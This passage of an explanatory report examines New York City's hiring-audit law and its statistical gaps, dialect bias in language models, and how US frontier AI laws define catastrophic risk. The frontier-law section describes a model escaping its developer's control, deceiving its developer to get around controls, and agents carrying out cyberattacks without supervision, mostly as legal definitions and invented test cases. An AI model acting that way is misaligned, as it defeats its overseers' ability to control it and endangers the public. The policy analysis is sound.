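| Over 40 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.33 | No |

If the age mix is also the same in every racial group, all 23 required ratios equal 1.0. The audit then shows no disparity, even though the tool rejected 160 older applicants whom it would have selected at the younger group's rate.

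Real groups differ in age, so some of the effect of age might show up in the published figures. If 60% of the men but only 40% of the women were over 40, 36% of men and 44% of women would get through, a ratio of 0.82. A reader would see a modest disadvantage for men, with the ratio still above the four-fifths threshold, and couldn't tell that age was the cause.

The first algorithmic hiring bias case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, concerned age. According to Wright and colleagues, the system automatically screened out all older applicants. But adding age to the categories in New York City's audits might not have caught this. If someone had typed in an age limit, the law would not have applied, because no computer would have chosen the inputs or weights.

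### Why so few employers publish an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The employers were a random sample from a list of mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the jobs were mostly professional. Wright and colleagues checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed any. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

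Wright and colleagues warn against reading this as 5% compliance. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one that falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report somewhere hard to find, or may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 firms that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some of those were probably right.

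The people Groves and colleagues interviewed also agreed that the definition left large loopholes, and those who knew how the law came about blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. In the last round of public comments on the rules, civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

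The law may also have led some employers to avoid the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York City employers had done so even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. In these cases, a missing audit could mean that the law had worked, or at least that it had changed how employers hired. Whether applicants benefited is unclear, because nobody publishes impact ratios for the human recruiters who take over.

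Employers that commission an audit have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a case. Wright and colleagues estimate that the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for breaking the law, or $1,500 a day. If an employer thinks it has a 1-in-100 chance of paying the full amount, its expected fine is about $5,500, and a discrimination suit could easily cost more. Several auditors in the Groves interviews had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

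Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined in the early reports were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, if not most, would fall below that level. One employer had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. We would expect to see this if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they were.

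### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Because the city had prescribed the groups and the formula, the researchers could combine audits by eleven auditors in one dataset.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386 because the two count different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The later collection is also much bigger. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, so an audit that only compared men with women overall would have missed them. The list does seem to reveal disparities worth examining among the groups it names.

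How far to trust the ratios is less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and had to leave those people out. Sometimes they left out far more people than they counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

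*s* / (*n* + *x*)  and  (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

A group's selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if it selected them all. In the city's résumé example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. The Black selection rate could therefore be anything from 170/640, or 27%, to 420/640, or 66%. If the white selection rate stays at 52%, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate, published as 0.84, could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27.

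In this worst case, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed their missing data could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The range is wide because of poor record-keeping about sex and race, the two characteristics the law names.

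City guidance forbids auditors to fill in missing data by inferring an applicant's race or sex, but Groves and colleagues heard that some did it anyway, often from names. One auditor's client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and the city has set no requirements for that test data. About 16% of the reports relied on it, and in at least one, the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group whatever the real tool does, so a ratio close to 1.0 in such an audit is no evidence that the tool treats groups similarly.

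Nearly every auditor reported only on the required groups, though they were free to add more. This isn't very surprising, because employers who pay for an extra ratio get either a good result that nobody asked for or a bad one that a lawyer can use against them.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

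These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted their results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law and stands to gain if the city enforces it more strictly. The department did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office for these reviews, though it could have done both.

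All 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The Comptroller's comparison therefore covers only companies that had at least tried to comply, and the count of 17 problems leaves out companies that should have published an audit and didn't. The 17 are also *potential* violations, and the city declined to investigate them all fully.

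The department mostly waits for complaints, but callers had trouble reaching it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to raise the matter with the employer they were complaining about. Even if the helpline worked, applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them wouldn't know to complain.

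The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources restricted it to responding to complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to look for violations without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, saying that the law allows such investigations but the department rarely conducts them.

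Shortly after those refusals, the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes his first ten months. The department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech around the start of October, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Those laws include Local Law 144, though the department also has junk fees, subscriptions and personalised pricing to pursue.

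### Is the list to blame?

An audit law can fall short because its list lacks a category, because it defines covered tools too narrowly, or because nobody enforces it. Each problem has a different remedy, so it matters which explanation the evidence supports.

The most direct evidence of weakness concerns enforcement. Two sets of officials reviewed the same 32 companies, and one found at least 17 times as many problems as the other. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

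The narrow definition probably explains many of the missing audits. Wright and colleagues heard from 23 of 26 employers that the law did not apply to them. Auditors also called the definition too narrow, though they earn more when the law covers more tools. Nobody knows how many employers use such tools or how heavily they rely on them, so we can't tell how many audits a broader definition would produce.

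The studies of compliance could hardly have found anything about the categories the law leaves out. The Comptroller's staff were checking whether companies had followed the law, which doesn't require an age ratio. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't calculate age ratios because the reports contained no ages. They recommend that future laws cover more categories, including disability, pregnancy and age, but they base this on the long history of hiring discrimination on these grounds, not on the 116 audits. The worked example above shows that a tool can reject older people and pass, but not how many tools do.

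Low compliance is not evidence that the council chose the wrong groups, since an employer who publishes nothing about women and men would presumably have published nothing about age either. The audits also don't show that the chosen groups were sufficient. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, which might help, but the study would miss the applicants those tools reject if it covered only employees.

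Stronger enforcement would help at once with sex and race, but it would achieve nothing for age until the list changed. Suppose 100 employers all use tools that treat older applicants badly. If the council added age to the list, the public could learn about five of those tools even if only five employers published an audit. Under the current list, the public would learn about none of them even if the department got all 100 employers to publish, because no audit includes age. A longer list also has statistical drawbacks.

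The council could also have attached consequences to the audit results. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal policy group, notes that Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. New York City's older human rights law still applies to hiring tools, but the Commission on Human Rights enforces it. The department responsible for the audits passes applicants' complaints that a tool discriminated on to the commission.

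## Would a longer list of groups solve the problem?

Adding age to New York City's list would be fairly easy, and the council could then add disability, religion, pregnancy and sexual orientation. But each addition multiplies the number of groups to compare, and some failures affect people who don't form a demographic group.

### How fast the list grows

If each attribute has two values, such as over 40 or not, and disabled or not, an auditor can define a group by fixing each attribute at either value or ignoring it. With *k* attributes, there are 3ᵏ definitions. One of them ignores every attribute and so includes everybody, which leaves 3ᵏ − 1 groups.

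For two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, the same calculation gives the city's 23 ratios (3 × 8 − 1). Adding age with two values would raise the total to 71 (3 × 8 × 3 − 1), and adding disability as well would raise it to 215.

Many of the groups contain too few people for an auditor to tell whether a disparity reflects bias in the tool or chance, even though a computer can calculate thousands of ratios in seconds.

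### How many applicants a comparison needs

Suppose that in the long run a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor wants to detect this difference, and accepts the usual error rates: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool is fair, and a 20% chance of missing the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

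The first bracket comes from the two error rates, the second measures how much selections vary by chance, and the last is the difference to detect. Because that difference is squared, detecting a gap between 45% and 50% takes about four times as many people, or 1,562 per group.

Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the impact ratio with an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. With groups of that size, an auditor would detect a real ten-point difference only about 30% of the time.

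A group that makes up 2% of applicants reaches 385 members only when 19,250 people apply. If the comparison group is very large, about 190 members are enough, but that still takes more than 9,000 applicants. Groups defined by combinations of attributes are even smaller. The table assumes that each attribute splits the applicants in half and that the attributes are unrelated.

| Two-valued attributes | Groups | Share of applicants in the smallest groups | Applicants needed for 385 in each | False alarms expected from a fair tool |
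|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 in 4 | 1,540 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 242 | 1 in 32 | 12,320 | 12 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 1 in 1,024 | 394,240 | 2,952 |

The last column shows the problem of repeated testing. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who makes 59,048 comparisons will wrongly flag a fair tool about 2,952 times. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

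Correcting for the number of tests can change the findings even with a short list of groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of résumés that were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. For two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the difference in how they treated the names was significant at the ordinary 5% threshold but not at the corrected threshold of 0.36% (5% ÷ 14).

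Correcting for 59,048 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to below one in a million and raises the sample needed per group from 385 to about 1,630. That is only a fourfold increase, so repeated testing is probably a smaller obstacle than the size of the groups.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a tool that accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If there are equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 1.0 for both sex and race, even though the tool accepts no Black women. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

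New York City's combinations of sex and race would expose this tool, but not one that did the same with sex and age. Such patterns can also arise without anyone intending them. Kearns and colleagues found similar ones when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes further experiments in which common methods for making a system fair often worked for each group separately but failed for combinations of groups.

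Kearns and colleagues propose searching for the worst-treated combination instead of listing combinations in advance. The auditor gives a learning program each applicant's protected attributes, such as sex and race, and uses it to predict the tool's decisions from those alone. In the example above, predictions based on sex alone or race alone are right half the time, which is no better than chance. The rule "Black men get in and nobody else does" is right for 75% of applicants, because it fails only for white women. For a tool that selects half of all applicants, Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a rule and finding an unfairly treated group are essentially the same problem.

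The researchers also prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can always find a badly treated group when one exists. Checking all 59,048 groups formed from ten attributes is easy, but thirty attributes give about 206 trillion. In practice, ordinary learning programs often find good rules anyway, and the researchers used them on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. Anyone with the data can confirm that a group found by the search is badly treated. But if the search finds nothing, the tool may be fair or the program may have missed a group, so that result is hard to use as a legal pass mark.

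The search also has to give small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the applicants by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. If a tool selects 50% of all applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of them, the group scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A group that makes up 1% of applicants scores only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, even if the tool rejects every member. An auditor who investigated only scores above 0.01 would therefore miss the second group.

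Some discount of this kind is unavoidable. Without it, a critic could define a group as exactly the people the tool wrongly rejected, and every imperfect tool would look unfair. But the discount means that the search, like the city's exclusion of groups under 2%, protects small minorities least.

### Traits that nobody recorded

An auditor can examine only the attributes recorded in the data. American employers have a reason to record sex and race, because the EEO-1 form includes them, yet most New York City audits lacked this information for some applicants. The form does not include disability, religion or sexual orientation. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about a disability before making a job offer, but employers may invite applicants to volunteer the information for affirmative action.

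Employers could ask applicants about more characteristics, but applicants who expect discrimination have good reason not to answer, so those who do answer may be the people with the least to fear. A file of applicants' religions and sexual orientations could also leak, or help a prejudiced manager to discriminate. Even published results can identify individuals. If only one applicant was a disabled Muslim woman over 40, a selection rate of 0% for that group reveals that she was not selected.

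Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate of applicants whose background is unknown, which requires no new questions. If the auditor in the city's résumé example reported that the tool selected 125 of the 250 applicants of unknown background, the possible range for the selection rate of Black applicants would narrow from 27–66% to 33–57%. This helps only with traits that employers have recorded for most people, so it would do little for religion.

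Researchers can avoid the need for personal data by inventing the applicants. Gao and colleagues wrote both résumés in each pair and chose the names. The same method would work for disability, with one résumé mentioning a wheelchair basketball team and the other an ordinary basketball team. This method shows how a model responds to a signal, but not how a particular employer's real applicants fared.

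### A prejudice with no column

The method can also reveal failures that don't correspond to any trait on an application form. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested twelve versions of older language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave the models the same thoughts in standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up") and in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up"), a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They never mentioned race in the prompts.

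The models matched the dialect's speakers to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top descriptions included "brilliant" and "intelligent", but its top descriptions of the dialect's speakers included "suspicious" and "aggressive". A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback had improved the direct answers but left the hidden associations largely unchanged.

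A racial category would capture only part of a tool's bias against a dialect. Suppose that 10% of Black applicants write in the dialect, and that the tool selects 25% of them and 50% of everyone else. The selection rate for all Black applicants is then 47.5%, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.95 to the rate for other applicants. The ratio for applicants who write in the dialect is 0.5, but the audit doesn't report it because dialect isn't one of its categories.

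### What newer models do

Judged by names alone, racial bias in hiring looks nearly solved, or even reversed. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by up to 3 points, though two of those nine results were no longer significant after the correction.

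*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested names and dialect on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. But all 19 also rated people as less hireable when they introduced themselves in African American English, and the share of favourable answers fell by about 30 percentage points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors can most easily see, and warns that a model could look unbiased in an audit based only on names.

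The dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs of texts, though the agreement among 19 models makes a fluke unlikely. Some employers would defend the lower ratings. Someone hiring a press officer has a reason to prefer standard written English, but such a reason is harder to find for a warehouse job, and both versions of each text had the same content.

Ranking applicants against each other may make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning in different dialects, first separately and then together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference between the ratings of the two dialects grew by about half when it saw both tweets at once. Other versions of Llama, one of the models tested, did not show the increase consistently. Retraining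 a Llama model to score both dialects alike reduced the difference for about half of the traits when it rated tweets separately, and worked less reliably when it compared them. An auditor who tests a ranking tool one applicant at a time could therefore underestimate its bias.

Adding "dialect" to the list would raise the question of which dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities in tenants, neighbours and roommates. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English when the models judged tenants, but worse when they judged roommates. A single figure for Nigerian applicants would average the two varieties and could hide both effects. Abdullah and Orji know of no guidelines that require developers to test for such bias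 before release. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) documents similar bias in models' decisions about speakers of regional dialects, a group that American lists of races would not include.

Other failures have even less to do with demographic groups:

- Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models mark interview answers out of five. Confident answers averaged 3.28, while answers with the same content but phrases such as "I think" averaged 2.61. Women use slightly more of these phrases in interviews, about 22 per thousand words compared with 20 for men. With so small a difference between the sexes, an audit of men and women would barely register the penalty, however much it cost a cautious speaker of either sex.
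- Models also prefer résumés that they wrote themselves to equivalent ones by people, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). The disadvantaged group is everyone who didn't use the right chatbot.
- The wording of the job advert can change the result too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models acting as recruiters gave Black candidates an average score of 8.45 when the advert used inclusive language, and 6.25 when it used coded language that favoured insiders. A racial category could reveal this, but only if the auditor used the employer's own adverts.

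These experiments show that researchers keep finding new differences to test. All the experiments used language models with researchers' prompts, not the commercial tools employers have bought, so we can't tell from them how many real applicants have lost jobs this way.

### Banning discrimination without choosing a statistic

Some laws avoid choosing groups and formulas by prohibiting discrimination on many grounds and leaving the method of proof open. Under California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, for example, an employer can break the law by using an automated system that discriminates on grounds including race, age, religion, national origin, gender and disability. According to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025), the rules cover both direct discrimination and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice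 harms one group more than others. Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years, as Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) notes.

California's rules treat bias testing as evidence. In a discrimination case, it matters whether the employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results. The rules prescribe no formula and no annual report. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues list testing among the requirements in *California approves landmark AI employment regulations*. Barnes & Thornburg's description is closer to the text, advising employers to document testing so that they can show they complied.

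Colorado tried to go further with a 2024 AI act that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions and to carry out yearly impact assessments. Its definition of the term covered about a dozen traits, including age, disability, religion and limited proficiency in English, plus any other trait that state or federal law protects. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the term was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

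Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act on 14 May, before the original could take effect. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." The new law applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Discrimination by automated tools remains illegal because the new law applies the state's existing discrimination laws to them (DLA Piper, 2026).

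| | New York City | California, 2025 rules | Colorado, 2024 act (never in force) | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits covered | Sex, race and ethnicity | Broad list | Broad list | Those in existing discrimination laws |
| Main duty | Commission and publish an audit | Don't discriminate; keep records | Take reasonable care; assess impact yearly | Give notice; keep records; offer human review |
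| Prescribed statistic | Impact ratio | None | None | None |
| Is a biased result itself a violation? | Not under the audit law | It can be | It could have been evidence of too little care | It can be, under the existing laws |

The broad wording covers much more. If a hiring tool rejected a Californian because of their dialect, they could argue that it had a disparate impact on Black applicants, even though no rule mentions dialect. Older discrimination laws are similarly broad. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims on behalf of older workers as well as women and Black applicants.

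But someone has to bring a case, usually without knowing how the tool treated anybody else. California's four years of records should help once a case begins, but a rejected applicant won't learn from them that there is a case to bring. Employers are also less certain how much testing is enough. Each company chooses its own tests, as with the safety frameworks that California's S.B. 53 requires, so nobody can compare the results the way they could compare impact ratios. Colorado's yearly assessments might have shown whether a broad duty can also produce comparable evidence, but the state repealed the requirement before any company had to complete one.

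## Which dangers do American frontier AI laws and bills name?

American laws on frontier models list dangers, whereas New York City's hiring law lists groups of people. Most of the frontier laws list nearly the same dangers: a model that helps someone build a weapon, a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without supervision, and a model that escapes its developer's control. A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

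California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI. Congress has enacted none, but its members have proposed several bills, including one from 2025 with a much broader list of dangers.

### How one definition spread

California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, calls its listed dangers "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people. An amendment in March 2026 brought its wording close to California's. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, FPF's comparison of state and federal texts, notes that both states count only harm from a single incident.

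The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats most of California's definition. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four others. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must meet four conditions:

- **Likelihood.** The risk is "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work on the model would materially contribute to the harm.
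- **Size.** The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- **Concentration.** The harm arises from a single incident.
- **Route.** In that incident, the model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

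The definition leaves out information that anyone can find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Small differences in wording can change which harms a law covers. S.B. 53's weapons provision doesn't include cyber weapons. If a gang directed a model to write malicious software that did $3 billion of damage, S.B. 53 probably wouldn't cover the case, because the gang supervised the work and so it wouldn't count as an unsupervised cyberattack either. The FRONTIER Act would cover it as help with a cyber weapon, unless the same help was publicly available.

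S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, ended its list of dangers with "other grave harms" to public safety of comparable severity, which let it cover dangers it didn't name. S.B. 53 has no such ending, so its list covers only the dangers it names.

The federal definition also became narrower during drafting. FPF notes that a June 2026 draft lacked the July bill's requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

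### Testing the definition on invented cases

The table tests the July text on five events. It assumes in each case that the event was foreseeable and that nothing worse was.

| Invented event | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, acting alone, attacks a hospital's computers and 40 patients die | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of one agent attack 250 clinics over a year, and two patients die at each | Yes, in total | Probably not | Yes |
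| A model escapes its developer's control and publishes the medical records of 30 million people | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A model running a chemical plant without supervision misjudges a valve setting, and 80 people die | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent, acting alone, hacks a manufacturer, wrecks $300 million of equipment and takes $5 billion off its share price | No | Yes | Yes |

Each event fails at least one condition, so the July text would probably count none of them.

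The 40 deaths fall short by eleven people. Eleven serious injuries would close the gap, because the text appears to count the dead and the injured together. It doesn't combine people with money, however, so 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would fall short on both. (At exactly 50 deaths, the bill and its summary differ. The bill requires "more than 50", while the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives "50+".)

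In practice the limit is less abrupt, because the definition is about risk before the event. If the hospital treats 5,000 patients, an attack that killed 40 might easily have killed 60, so the developer should have planned for it as a catastrophic risk even though fewer than 50 people died.

The 500 deaths at the clinics show why "single incident" matters, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. One lawyer could argue that a year of attacks by the same model, using the same technique, is one incident, and another could argue that it is 250 incidents. Theft raises the same question. If agents steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total is $2 billion, but no victim loses anything close to $1 billion. Large-scale fraud by AI would probably involve many small thefts like these rather than one enormous robbery.

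The leaked medical records might seriously harm millions of people without killing anybody or destroying anything. The bill counts intangible property as property, so a lawyer could try to put a value on the records, but a patient's privacy isn't obviously property. A hiring model that wrongly rejected two million older applicants would be even further outside what the bill covers, because it wouldn't have caused harm in any of the ways the bill lists.

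The chemical plant is the oddest case because the bill may not cover it, even though 80 people die at once and no human was supervising. Killing someone through carelessness is usually manslaughter, and the bill lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft. It also omits arson. A court would have to decide when an AI's conduct "would constitute murder", which usually depends on the killer's state of mind. A government lawyer might argue that a model that misjudges a valve has evaded its user's control, but most people would say it had made a mistake.

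The manufacturer's loss would be large enough only if it included the fall in its share price, which the bill excludes from property. The exclusion is practical because share prices move for many reasons, and without it a minor hack could count as a catastrophe if it happened during a bad week on the stock market.

### What depends on the definition

Several provisions of the July text depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that assesses their safety measures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the summary describes as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. None of these provisions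 would cover a danger that the definition leaves out.

Incident reports would cover more. Developers would have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that three of them require no harm. These are unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), loss of control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In the case of the medical records, the government would learn that the model had escaped, but it could not use its emergency power unless the escape also threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

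The definition also affects how the verification organizations decide whether a model is safe enough. Under the July text, they consider whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test would count every kind of benefit but only some harms. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a listed catastrophe that would cost $500 billion. The expected cost is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the same model will also do $18 billion of harm through many small frauds, the public loses $3 billion overall (20 − 5 − 18). But no single fraud is large enough to be a catastrophic risk, so the model still passes unless the assessor subtracts the fraud losses from its benefits.

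### Why 10²⁶ operations?

The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California and New York already use. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly 3,200 years to reach the threshold, while 20,000 such chips running at full speed would need 58 days.

Researchers often estimate the computation with a simple formula:

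*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments it reads in training. A model with 500 billion values that reads 20 trillion fragments uses about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. But the FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains the model further by rewarding good answers. If that takes another 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bill covers the model.

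The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can know whether the finished model will be able to help with a biological weapon. The threshold therefore determines who has to look for dangers but doesn't show which models are dangerous.

The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to a model's abilities. A small company can train its model on a larger model's answers and gain some of that model's abilities with relatively little computation. The July text does not expressly count the computation used to train the larger model. It also doesn't count the computation a model uses after release, although many models do better on hard problems when given more time.

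The FRONTIER Act combines the computing threshold with two financial ones. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a powerful model before it had any customers would have too little revenue to count as large, so it would not need a safety framework or a yearly audit. It would still have to publish a report on the model and tell the government about critical incidents, and it would still be subject to the emergency power.

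### Who can move the threshold?

The July text lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The critical essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out this limit. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to determine "whether an increase is warranted".

This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary choose thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the computing threshold, because more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations, and many of those models may be harmless by then. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations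 today, and developers halve the requirement every year. In two years it will take 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The Under Secretary could then exempt harmless models but could not extend the bill's duties to the dangerous ones.

For the financial thresholds, allowing only increases makes more sense, since inflation steadily brings smaller companies within a fixed dollar amount.

Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November her office released a section-by-section summary and promised the full text later, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer bills but doesn't mention the thresholds. It is therefore unclear whether the regulator could now lower them.

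From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and report to the legislature. It can recommend changes, including a higher or lower threshold, but can't make them itself. If it recommended a change in January 2027 and the legislature agreed that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

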